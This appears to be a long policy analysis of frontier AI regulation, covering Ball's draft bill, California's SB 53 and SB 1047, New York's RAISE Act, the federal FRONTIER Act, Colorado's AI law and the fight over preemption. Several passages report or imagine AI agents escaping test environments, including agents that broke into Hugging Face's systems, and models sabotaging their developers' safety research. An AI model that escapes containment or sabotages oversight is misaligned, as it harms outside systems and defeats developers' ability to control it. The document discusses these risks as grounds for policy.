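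Access rules can also shut out legitimate defenders. A security specialist quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* says that Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the July attack. They used the open GLM-5.2 instead. Some researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them behind attackers who use open models without safeguards. Looser rules would help these researchers but would also make it easier for criminals to pose as defenders.

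### Where defence falls short

Biology is harder to defend than software because a company can send a patch to millions of machines overnight, but nobody can vaccinate people that fast. Regulators authorised the first Covid vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, which was exceptionally quick. An international coalition wants to cut that to 100 days. If an outbreak began with 100 cases and doubled every week, it would still reach about 2 million cases in 100 days unless other measures slowed it.

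Toner's suggestions include stockpiles of protective equipment and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, which officials can buy before the pathogen is known. Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on the earlier steps of an attack, since an attacker still has to obtain materials and learn practical skills. That is sensible, but screening would have to be very reliable, because one missed order could do far more harm than one unpatched computer.

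Many likely targets cannot pay for better security. The United States has about 150,000 public water systems, many of which serve small towns and employ no computer security specialists. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in credits for its models, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak*, but a model that finds a flaw in a pump controller is little use to a town that cannot afford a new one. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic who argues that hospitals also cannot adapt as quickly as ransomware gangs, which can change tactics in a week.

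Defence also helps much less against a model that acts against its own developer. Toner excludes this risk from her argument because people have long adapted to the misuse of tools but have never had to adapt to machines more capable than themselves. The buffer doesn't help either, because it starts when a capability first appears, and by then the model is already running inside the company that built it. Rozenshtein and colleagues warn that some of the most serious future risks may come from models that companies use only internally. Stronger security on outside networks can still stop some escapes, since OpenAI's agents had to break into Hugging Face like any other intruder, but it cannot stop a model from sabotaging its developer's safety research.

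### Defences that are also regulation

Some defences work only if the law requires them. A DNA supplier that screens its orders has higher costs than one that doesn't, and attackers can buy from the one that doesn't. Mandatory screening is an ex ante rule on companies that have done nothing wrong, so it is partly "extraordinary" by Narayanan and Kapoor's test. But it is fairly easy to justify on their terms because it costs little and also works against biological attacks that don't involve AI.

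Europe has gone further in placing duties on companies that can stop attacks. Since October 2024, British banks have had to pay back up to £85,000 to most people tricked into sending money to scammers, which gives the banks a reason to question suspicious payments. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of connected devices to fix security flaws after the sale.

These duties can meet as much resistance as rules on AI. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. Three states sued, with support from water industry groups that objected to the cost and the agency's use of its authority. A court suspended the requirement, and the agency withdrew it in October. A law that made every water system secure would burden thousands of small systems, rather than the handful of rich companies that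 frontier laws cover, so legislators who prefer this approach would probably have to fund much of the work.

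## Narrow laws: disclosure, company-level coverage and expiry dates

Some sceptics of frontier AI regulation would accept a law that applies to a few rich companies and mainly makes them publish information. Dean Ball, who would leave most oversight of AI to courts and private verifiers, drafted a complete bill of this kind for Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025). He writes in it that prescriptive rules do not suit a technology this young, but he would still make the largest developers explain how they handle catastrophic risk.

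### Ball's draft

Ball's bill covers developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years. Each would have to publish a safety framework like those leading developers already have, including the conditions under which it would stop training or releasing a model. Developers could leave out trade secrets if they described what they removed and kept a full copy for five years.

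Developers with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States would also publish a "model spec" if minors might use their products. The spec describes how a model should behave, including what it must never do and whose instructions it follows when a user and a business customer disagree.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would treat a missing or incomplete document as an unfair or deceptive business practice. But the bill sets no minimum level of safety and would let developers choose their own deadlines for reporting accidents. It also doesn't explicitly require developers to follow the framework, though the FTC can already act against companies that deceive customers with false promises.

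In return, for three years states could not impose new duties on how developers build, test or release models in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. "Disclosure" includes safety assessments, so the ban would cover much of what state frontier laws require. Ball's bill omits the liability shield he proposes elsewhere for certified developers. In the bill, he only asks courts to consider how a developer distributed its model and how much control it had when the harm occurred.

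### The state laws

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. Smaller companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish the model reports and report serious incidents, but don't need a framework. The law protects employees who report dangers and penalizes large developers that don't follow their own frameworks, which makes their voluntary promises legally binding.

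The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to SB 53, though it requires faster incident reports and creates a new office in the state's financial regulator.

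Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in spring 2026. IAPP's *A view from DC a bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* identifies independent audits as the main difference between SB 315 and the other two states' laws. Audits are also central to the federal FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors first circulated in June 2026 as part of a larger draft.

| | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Outside audits | Highest penalty | Start |
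|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's draft | $1 billion in AI research spending over 3 years | Developer chooses | None | FTC penalties | 180 days after enactment |
| California SB 53 | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | 72 hours | None | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 |
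| June 2026 federal draft | Over $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days | Every 6 months | $1 million per day | Not enacted |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 3 years | 72 hours | Yearly, plus reviews at least every 6 months for the largest | $1 million per violation per day | Mostly 1 year after enactment |

The penalties are small relative to a large company's revenue. A $1 million fine would take 0.0025% of annual revenue from a developer that earns $40 billion. A daily fine of $1 million would be more serious, reaching 0.25% after 100 days.

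### How disclosure could change behaviour

Suppose a developer's framework promises to disconnect test machines from the internet, but a manager skips this step to save time and an AI agent escapes. A victim who sued for negligence could show the jury the promise as evidence that the company knew what reasonable care required. An engineer who noticed the shortcut would know it broke a written rule, and SB 53 might protect her if she reported it.

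Insurers could compare frameworks before setting premiums, and hospitals could compare them before choosing a model. They would learn less from incident reports, because SB 53 keeps individual reports confidential and the FRONTIER Act would give Congress only anonymous totals. An insurer could see, for example, that the industry had 12 serious incidents in a year, but not whether one developer had ten of them.

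Researchers disagree about how much disclosure helps, even when the information is much easier to understand than a 40-page AI safety framework. In 1998 Los Angeles County began making restaurants display letter grades for hygiene. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-related illness by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues reanalysed the data and found no clear effect once they accounted for an earlier salmonella outbreak.

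A law that penalizes companies for breaking their own promises also encourages vague promises. A developer that promises 200 hours of testing breaks the law if it stops after 150, while one that promises "appropriate" testing can hardly break it. Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks already use loose language. To address this, the FRONTIER Act has the Commerce Department set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year.

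A developer can also weaken its framework. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause training. The law allows such changes if the company publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Because California dropped audits from the bill, the state may not learn that a developer has ignored its framework unless an employee comes forward or something goes wrong.

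Disclosure can still be worthwhile if the aim is to learn. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a frontier AI law should, at least for now, mainly help the public and policymakers understand the risks. A company could comply fully with disclosure rules without making its models any safer, but legislators would have better evidence for the next law.

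### The trouble with compute thresholds

Compute thresholds are based on the assumption that the models trained with the most computation are the most dangerous. Ball and the law professor Ramakrishnan argue that OpenAI's o1 undermined this assumption in 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem before answering, so its ability depended partly on how much computation it used for each answer, which a training threshold does not count.

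People disagree about whether o1 crossed the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the argument rests on o1-mini, a smaller version that outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan are almost certain that o1-mini fell below the threshold.

Training computation is also hard to define. Suppose a developer uses 0.85 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.20 × 10^26 to generate practice problems for it. The model crosses the threshold only if the law counts both, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. Legislators also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Two states could set different rules, and a developer could arrange its training to stay just below the threshold.

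A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computation gets cheaper, ordinary companies will use more than 10^26 operations to train models that are no longer at the frontier. California legislators tried to solve this in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, by covering only models whose training computation also cost at least $100 million.

### Covering companies instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to companies that spend heavily on frontier research, for example more than $1 billion a year. They expect the list of such companies to change more slowly than the technology, and think legislators without technical training could follow it more easily. The law would not cover start-ups, which would also save regulators' time.

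They also argue that much of the danger comes from how a company operates. A developer might fail to notice that an employee is sabotaging its safety systems, or let a foreign government steal a training method. It might combine hundreds of small models into a system that can do more than any of them alone. A rule on individual models could miss all of these risks. Similarly, American law often regulates banks as companies because bad management can quickly make a bank's safe product risky, whereas a drug rarely changes after it leaves the factory.

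Company-level coverage also avoids arguments about when a modified model becomes a new one. The law could require a developer to report at regular intervals on any major new abilities it has found in its systems, and to report sooner if it is about to take a step that might greatly increase the risk.

A developer could try to avoid the law by dividing its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and regulators have long experience treating related companies as one. Ball's draft adds related companies' spending together.

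A small company that builds a dangerous model is a harder problem. A start-up might spend $50 million adapting an open model to design pathogens. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have "any very good answer" for dangerous systems behind the frontier. They would favour massive investment in protecting infrastructure if such systems became common. They still think the largest developers need their own rules, because new dangers are likely to appear at those companies first. That is a good reason to cover large companies, but not to exclude small ones. A narrow rule on a dangerous activity, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, would apply to companies of any size.

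The choice between revenue and spending matters too. A laboratory that spent $2 billion of investors' money before selling anything would escape the main duties of SB 53, which depend on revenue, but not those of Ball's draft, which depend on spending.

The FRONTIER Act combines the two approaches. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and their duties increase with their revenue and spending. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this kind of combination a sensible intermediate step. But a large developer's framework would only need to cover its models above the threshold, so a model like o1-mini could still fall outside it. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so they could narrow the law if it covered too many models but could not extend it to a dangerous model it missed.

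### The FRONTIER Act's bargain

Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would accept audits and incident reports, and in exchange Congress would stop the states from imposing their own versions. The Act's terms have changed twice since June.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan first proposed the trade on 4 June 2026 in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that also covered education, jobs and cybersecurity. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the draft would have preempted every state law that specifically targeted the development of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI, and injured people could still have sued. The preemption would have ended after three years. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With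 Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the audit and disclosure duties would also expire, but the official summary gives an expiry date only for preemption.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could override all three state frontier laws. Brad Carson, head of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a floor set by the states into a "federal ceiling" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In a letter, 203 state legislators predicted that technology companies would use the provision in court to attack other state laws. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the draft's supporters and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, among the opponents of preemption.

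The sponsors then divided the draft into smaller bills. They introduced the safety rules on 23 July as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), with three levels of duty:

- Any developer with a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents.
- A large developer must also publish a framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for a yearly audit of whether it follows the framework.
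- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must also hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough.

The introduced bill would displace fewer state laws than the June draft, but it would do so permanently. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the June draft would have applied to a California law on disclosing training data. The introduced bill probably would not, because that law does not concern catastrophic risk. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers also seems to fall outside the three areas. But the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) confirms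 that the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue developers for breaking the federal law.

The bill also goes beyond disclosure by letting the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to stop training or using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison. In exchange, the bill would bar federal officials, including the president, from restricting a model on those grounds in any other way. That would benefit developers, because the White House considered licensing in May.

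In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King praises the bill for leaving detailed technical standards to the verifiers, who can change them as the technology develops. King works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours technological progress, so the bill has support beyond safety campaigners.

Trahan's outline of 19 November would let stricter state laws stand. Lau and colleagues report that her new version would also widen incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. She had not released the full text by 29 November. The bill already introduced will lapse when this Congress ends in January, so she will need to introduce a new one.

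The change matters most for future state laws. California's expert panel recommended mandatory independent testing the day before Trahan published her outline. The introduced bill would block a state law requiring such testing, while her rewrite would probably allow it.

Courts might struggle to decide which laws are stricter. If both covered the same incidents, a state law that required reports within 15 days would clearly be weaker than a federal law that allowed 72 hours. But if the state law also covered near misses that the federal law did not, it would allow more time for some incidents and be stricter about others, and a developer might have to follow parts of both. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC has suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts, Keith reports. That would give companies something close to a single set of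 rules, but much stricter rules than most of them wanted.

### Expiry dates

Legislators must vote again to keep any part of a law that has a sunset clause, and in a divided Congress the side that needs the new vote will probably lose. In Ball's draft, the ban on state rules ends after three years and the disclosure duties continue, so companies would need a new majority in Congress to extend the ban. If the disclosure duties expired instead, supporters of regulation would need a majority to renew them.

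At the December panel, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized the FRONTIER Act for a three-year freeze on state laws, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI." That three-year limit comes from the June draft. His objection applies even more strongly to the introduced bill, which has no expiry date.

Congress often renews expiring laws, but sometimes uses the deadline to change them. In 2001 it set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two became the legal basis for collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and Congress ended bulk collection when the provision came up for renewal in 2015. The deadline helped because legislators had learned something important since the previous vote.

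A useful law can also lapse by accident. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown, even though members of both parties wanted to renew it. Congress revived it temporarily in November, and the June AI draft would have extended it to 2035. If a duty to report AI incidents lapsed in the same way, officials could miss a serious warning during the gap.

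### Scheduled reviews

A review is less drastic than an expiry date, because the rule stays in force while officials decide whether to change it. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review its thresholds every two years and publish their reasons for changing or keeping them.

In 2007 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined nine agencies that had completed more than 1,300 reviews of their rules in six years. Reviews required by law usually ended with no change. Agencies more often took further action after reviews they had chosen to carry out, probably because they chose rules they already suspected were faulty.

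States have had mixed results with expiry dates. Texas has reviewed its agencies on a regular cycle since 1977 and has abolished or merged more than 80 of them. Its agencies expire unless the legislature renews them, so legislators cannot ignore a review. But of the 36 states that adopted expiry laws in the 1970s and early 1980s, about a dozen had repealed or suspended them by 1990, partly because the reviews took so much time. Frontier AI has only a few rules to review, so time should be less of a problem. Regulators will still need good incident data, or they will have little reason to change anything.

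### Regulatory sandboxes

In a regulatory sandbox, officials relax certain rules for a company while watching it test a product. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the White House asked Congress in its March 2026 framework to create sandboxes for AI.

Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known sandbox in 2016. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later found that companies raised about 15% more capital after joining it. That suggests investors liked the arrangement, but it is weak evidence on whether customers were safer or the regulator wrote better rules.

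Utah's AI office, created in 2024, can temporarily relax rules for companies that agree to conditions. One of its first agreements was with a company developing a mental health chatbot for teenagers. The office also studied such chatbots more widely, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires the chatbots to tell users they are not human and restricts the sale of users' data. Officials could study how a specific product worked before legislators wrote the law.

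Sandboxes suit products like these better than they suit frontier models. A hospital can try a diagnostic tool on 200 patients and stop if the tool makes mistakes, but a small trial is unlikely to reveal a rare catastrophic failure. Frontier developers also face few rules that a sandbox could relax. A legislature could still use a sandbox to compare ways of supervising these developers, for instance by letting a developer replace some of its paperwork with continuous access for an inspector.

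## How campaigns for and against regulation overreach

California enacted SB 53 a year after a stricter bill had failed, and the FRONTIER Act followed a failed attempt to stop states from regulating AI at all. People on each side call the other's failed proposal overreach, often meaning only that they disliked it. A more testable definition is that a demand overreaches if at least one of these is true:

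- It exceeds the evidence offered for it. An example would be a ban on all medical chatbots because one gave dangerous advice.
- It covers more people than the harm requires, such as a rule on biological weapons that also binds a florist with a chatbot on its website.
- It costs the campaign support it needs, such as the signature of a governor who would have accepted less.

A campaign can have enough evidence for its demand without knowing the precise probability of disaster. As Tokson argues, governments often act on risks they cannot calculate, though an expensive rule still needs better evidence than a cheap one. A campaign that loses has not necessarily overreached, because an opponent with more money can defeat a reasonable demand. To judge whether it overreached, it helps to ask whether it could have demanded less and what happened after the larger demand failed.

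### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version that legislators passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, along with expensive modifications of those models. Their developers had three sets of duties:

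- Before training, they had to protect the model from theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol.
- Before release, they had to test whether the model could cause mass casualties or a similar "critical harm", such as a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage. They could not release it if the risk was unreasonable.
- They had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

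If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. If that computation cost $1 billion, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Wiener had already made substantial concessions to win votes. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists most of the changes. Calvin worked for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigned for the bill.

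| Earlier version | Objection | Version that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers give "reasonable assurance" of safety | Nobody can foresee every use of a model | Developers take "reasonable care" |
| Lying in a safety certificate is perjury | Developers could go to jail | Civil penalties only |
| A new Frontier Model Division supervises developers | Too much bureaucracy and inflexible guidance | An existing agency and a nine-member board |
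| Penalties for violations that have harmed nobody | Nobody yet knows the best safety practices | Penalties only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Developers must be able to shut down "a covered model" | Nobody can shut down copies that people have downloaded | Applies only to models the developer controls |

Some of these objections misdescribed the bill, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) shows. Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, promoted the claim that programmers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The crime in question was perjury, which requires a statement that the person knows to be false. Other opponents said the bill would burden small start-ups, but these do not spend $100 million training a model. The worry about downloaded models was more reasonable, because the bill's wording was ambiguous until August.

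Brookings also overstates one of the concessions when it says the state could no longer sue before harm was imminent. Under the final text, the state could not seek penalties until then, but the attorney general could still ask a court to order a developer to stop breaking the law.

The bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The Senate vote was large enough to override a veto, but the Assembly vote was six short, so Wiener needed Governor Gavin Newsom's signature.

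Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but his main objection was to how the bill chose its targets. He argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, without considering whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on empirical study of where AI was heading.

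The point about small models has merit. The bill let officials update the computing threshold every year but not the $100 million threshold, so they could not have extended the bill to cheap models. The use-based rules he prefers work better for hiring software than for catastrophic risk. A stolen model that can attack power grids is dangerous even if its developer meant it for customer service.

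Zvi, a blogger who supported the bill, replied that it mostly required developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. That understates the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, since nobody knew how to judge reliably whether a risk was unreasonable. The evidence in 2024 was good enough to support light duties, such as reporting incidents, but weaker for the ban. Two weeks before the veto, Tokson called the bill "a small step in the right direction". It also covered few companies, so its clearest failure was not winning the governor's support.

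Supporters of SB 1047 could probably have won a weaker law by asking for less. According to Fortune (2024), Newsom wrote in his veto message that developers must adopt safety protocols, and he asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher who had opposed the bill, to propose new rules. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which left out SB 1047's ban on release, audits and shutdown duty. The veto caused little delay, since the penalties in both bills were due to start on 1 January 2026.

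Support for outside audits has since grown. OpenAI supported the two laws on AI auditors that Newsom signed in September 2026, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But unlike SB 1047, these laws leave audits voluntary.

### Colorado's 2024 AI Act

The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered "high-risk" automated systems, which help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It required their developers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination. A developer that followed the Act's documentation rules was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless evidence showed otherwise.

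Businesses that used the systems would also have had duties. A bank that scored loan applicants with AI, for example, would have had to run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact. According to Consumer Reports' *Colorado General Assembly passes artificial intelligence consumer protection bill*, the bank would also have had to tell applicants that it used AI, explain any refusal, and let them correct their data and appeal.

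The Act passed without enough committed supporters to survive. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but attached a letter about its possible effect on the industry. He told reporters that the February 2026 start date left time for improvements, according to The Colorado Sun (2024). Almost immediately, Polis, the Act's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, and the attorney general who would have to enforce it promised to revise it, according to The Colorado Sun (2026).

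A Colorado technology trade group complained that the Act's definition of AI could cover all software, and that people could appeal any decision they disliked. Consumer advocates thought the Act too weak, partly because it exempted many small businesses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) presented Polis's letter as a warning to other states.

Rodriguez tried to rewrite the Act in August 2025, but technology companies objected to his liability provisions. Facing defeat, he settled for delaying its implementation, according to The Sum & Substance's *Backers nix regulatory overhaul, delay implementation of Colorado AI law*. Polis then appointed a working group of business, labour and consumer representatives. The group published a draft in March 2026, and in May legislators passed a very similar bill by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other.

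The National Law Review's *Colorado’s New AI Act Targets Automated Decision-Making for Consequential Decisions* (2026) explains that the new law drops the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments. From January 2027, the bank must tell applicants that it uses an automated system and explain a refusal within 30 days. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), applicants can also correct their data and ask a person to reconsider a refusal.

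The new law removes the exemption for small businesses and a safe harbor for companies that follow recognised standards, according to The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). It therefore applies to more businesses, but their duties are much lighter.

Rodriguez has given two explanations for the change. He blamed the "massive amounts of money" that technology companies spent on lobbying, according to Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026). But when Polis signed the replacement, Rodriguez called his original law "pretty aggressive" and said he may have been ahead of his time, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). Both explanations are plausible. Lobbying was easier because the Act put demanding duties on many kinds of business, which gave each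 of them a reason to complain.

Colorado's 2024 Act already included the smaller demand, which was for rights to notice, explanation, correction and appeal, and these survived in some form in the replacement. If Colorado had passed only those rights, they might have taken effect in February 2026, 11 months earlier than they now will. But requiring notice does not make anyone check a system for bias. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative, voted for the replacement but said it did "nowhere near enough", and he plans to reopen the debate.

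### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

Opponents of state regulation made their largest demand in May 2025, when House Republicans put a clause in a tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Congress would have added no federal safety rules in return.

The ban fails all three parts of the definition. Its supporters mainly objected that conflicting rules would slow American developers, but the ban also threatened laws on deepfakes and hiring software. They offered forecasts of economic gains but little evidence that existing state laws had slowed anyone. They also needed the support of Republican senators, many of whom came from states where their own party had passed AI laws.

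Supporters of the ban realized too late that they needed to ask for less. In late June, Senator Ted Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to cut the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of performers' voices and likenesses. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Tech Times, 2026). The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters also voted for removal once the deal had collapsed.

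A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year. President Trump then turned to his executive order, and by June 2026 the demand in Congress had shrunk to the three-year limit in Obernolte and Trahan's draft. Even so, a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft on the day it appeared. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

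In mid-2025, Republicans controlled both chambers and could have offered Democrats the federal safety duties they wanted in exchange for narrow preemption. That deal might have attracted more votes, though Cruz's allies might have rejected the duties. Supporters of preemption are now in a worse position, because the incoming Democratic majority prefers floor preemption and the threat of preemption has not deterred the states. Tech Times cites a count of at least 1,561 AI bills in 45 state legislatures by March 2026.

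### Keeping a demand in proportion

These failures suggest habits that would help a campaign on either side, such as a campaign to prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face attack.

A proposal for regulation should begin by naming the harm it aims to prevent. "Stop AI agents under test from attacking outside computers" is much easier to defend than "make AI safe", because people can tell whether such an attack has happened. SB 1047 was mostly specific about harm, but its definition ended with "other grave harms" of comparable severity, which let opponents speculate about what else the bill might cover.

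The rule should then cover only the firms that can cause the harm. In this case, those might be the six or so companies that test highly capable hacking agents, but not the thousands of businesses that use a chatbot. Some rules need to cover more firms, such as those for DNA suppliers.

The group should also publish what it expects the rule to cost. If inspecting test networks costs each of six companies $10 million a year, the total is $60 million. If escapes would otherwise cause an average of $200 million of damage a year, the inspections pay for themselves by preventing at least 30% of it. Opponents may dispute every figure, but they have to offer better ones and should publish how they reached them. CCIA published the method behind its $600 billion estimate, which makes the estimate easy to criticise.

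Stronger duties can wait for an observable trigger. Holden Karnofsky, former head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, described this approach in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment has the form "if a model can do X, then safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays development or release if the safeguards are not ready. In his main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to keep users from easily getting that help.

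For the escaping agents, the law could require a developer whose agent reaches an outsider's computer to stop similar tests until an inspector confirms that the fault is fixed. People who expect another escape next month would get a strong rule without first having to win an argument about probabilities, because those who think it will never happen again should expect the rule to place almost no burden on developers.

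If-then commitments still depend on someone noticing the trigger, which has to be observable before the catastrophe happens. For biological weapons, the trigger would have to be a test result rather than an attack. Companies can also rewrite voluntary commitments, so the important ones need to be in law.

Finally, the group should say what evidence would change its mind. It might promise to support less frequent inspections if inspectors find no faults in two years that the developers had missed, and to call for prior approval of risky tests if there are two more escapes in a year. Similarly, a trade group that opposes regulation because it predicts many AI companies will leave a state could agree to drop its objection if none has left after two years.

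### When a demand is too small

Some people who fear catastrophe think campaigners are more likely to ask for too little than too much. A legislature that has just passed a disclosure law may feel it has dealt with AI and move on. Voters may also assume that a law with "safety" in its title makes them safe.

Research on climate policy supports the worry about false comfort. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein (2019), in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*, found that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a policy that enrolled households in green electricity by default. The effect disappeared when people learned how little the default would achieve. Campaigners for a disclosure law might avoid the same problem by admitting that the law does not require models to be safe.

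Some weak regulatory laws have stayed weak for decades, while others have been strengthened. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left about 60,000 existing chemicals on the American market without requiring safety tests. A court overturned most of a federal asbestos ban in 1991 because the agency had not met the Act's demanding conditions, yet Congress did not substantially strengthen the law until 2016. American drug law began with a weak statute in 1906 and became much stricter in 1938 and 1962. Each of those changes followed a drug disaster, so it is hard to know how much the earlier statutes contributed.

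Psychologists have tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to accept a larger one. Beaman and colleagues pooled the experiments in 1983 and found a weak effect on average, though many studies showed none. Most of the studies involved individuals doing small favours, so they may reveal little about legislatures.

There is somewhat better evidence that a large request can help a moderate one. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to accompany young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. About 17% agreed when this was the only request. When the researchers first asked for two years of weekly volunteering, which everyone refused, 50% agreed to the zoo trip. But in a second experiment the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. If politics works the same way, an extreme demand helps the group that makes it and then compromises,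 but not necessarily a separate moderate group.

Colorado partly fits this pattern. Businesses had a strong reason to negotiate while a strict law was due to take effect, and Rodriguez, who had sponsored that law, also sponsored the compromise.

Whether a campaign should start with a large demand depends on how failure would affect its chances of winning a smaller one. Suppose a weak bill has a 60% chance of passing and would remove 5% of some risk, while a strong bill has a 5% chance and would remove 40%. On average, the weak bill removes 3% of the risk and the strong one 2%. Trying the strong bill first and then falling back on the weak one removes 2% + 0.95 × 3% = 4.85%, if the failure doesn't change the weak bill's chance of passing. If the failure angers legislators so much that this chance falls to 10%, the total is only about 2.5%, and the campaign would do better to start with the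 weak bill. Starting with the strong bill is better only if the weak bill would still have more than about a 21% chance after the strong one failed.

The failure of SB 1047 doesn't seem to have prevented a weaker bill from passing, since SB 53 became law the following year. Supporters of preemption have done worse so far, because none of their smaller proposals has become law.

### The dispute over a pause

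The most far-reaching demand in this debate is to stop developing more capable AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer announced a pause in response.

Supporters of a pause argue that if nobody knows how to control much more capable systems, requiring developers to publish safety plans will mostly document that failure. Many also think campaigners should ask for what they believe is necessary, because legislators cannot respond to a danger if experts play it down in order to seem reasonable. Such a group can still support a modest bill without losing much, as long as the bill does not take up most of its time.

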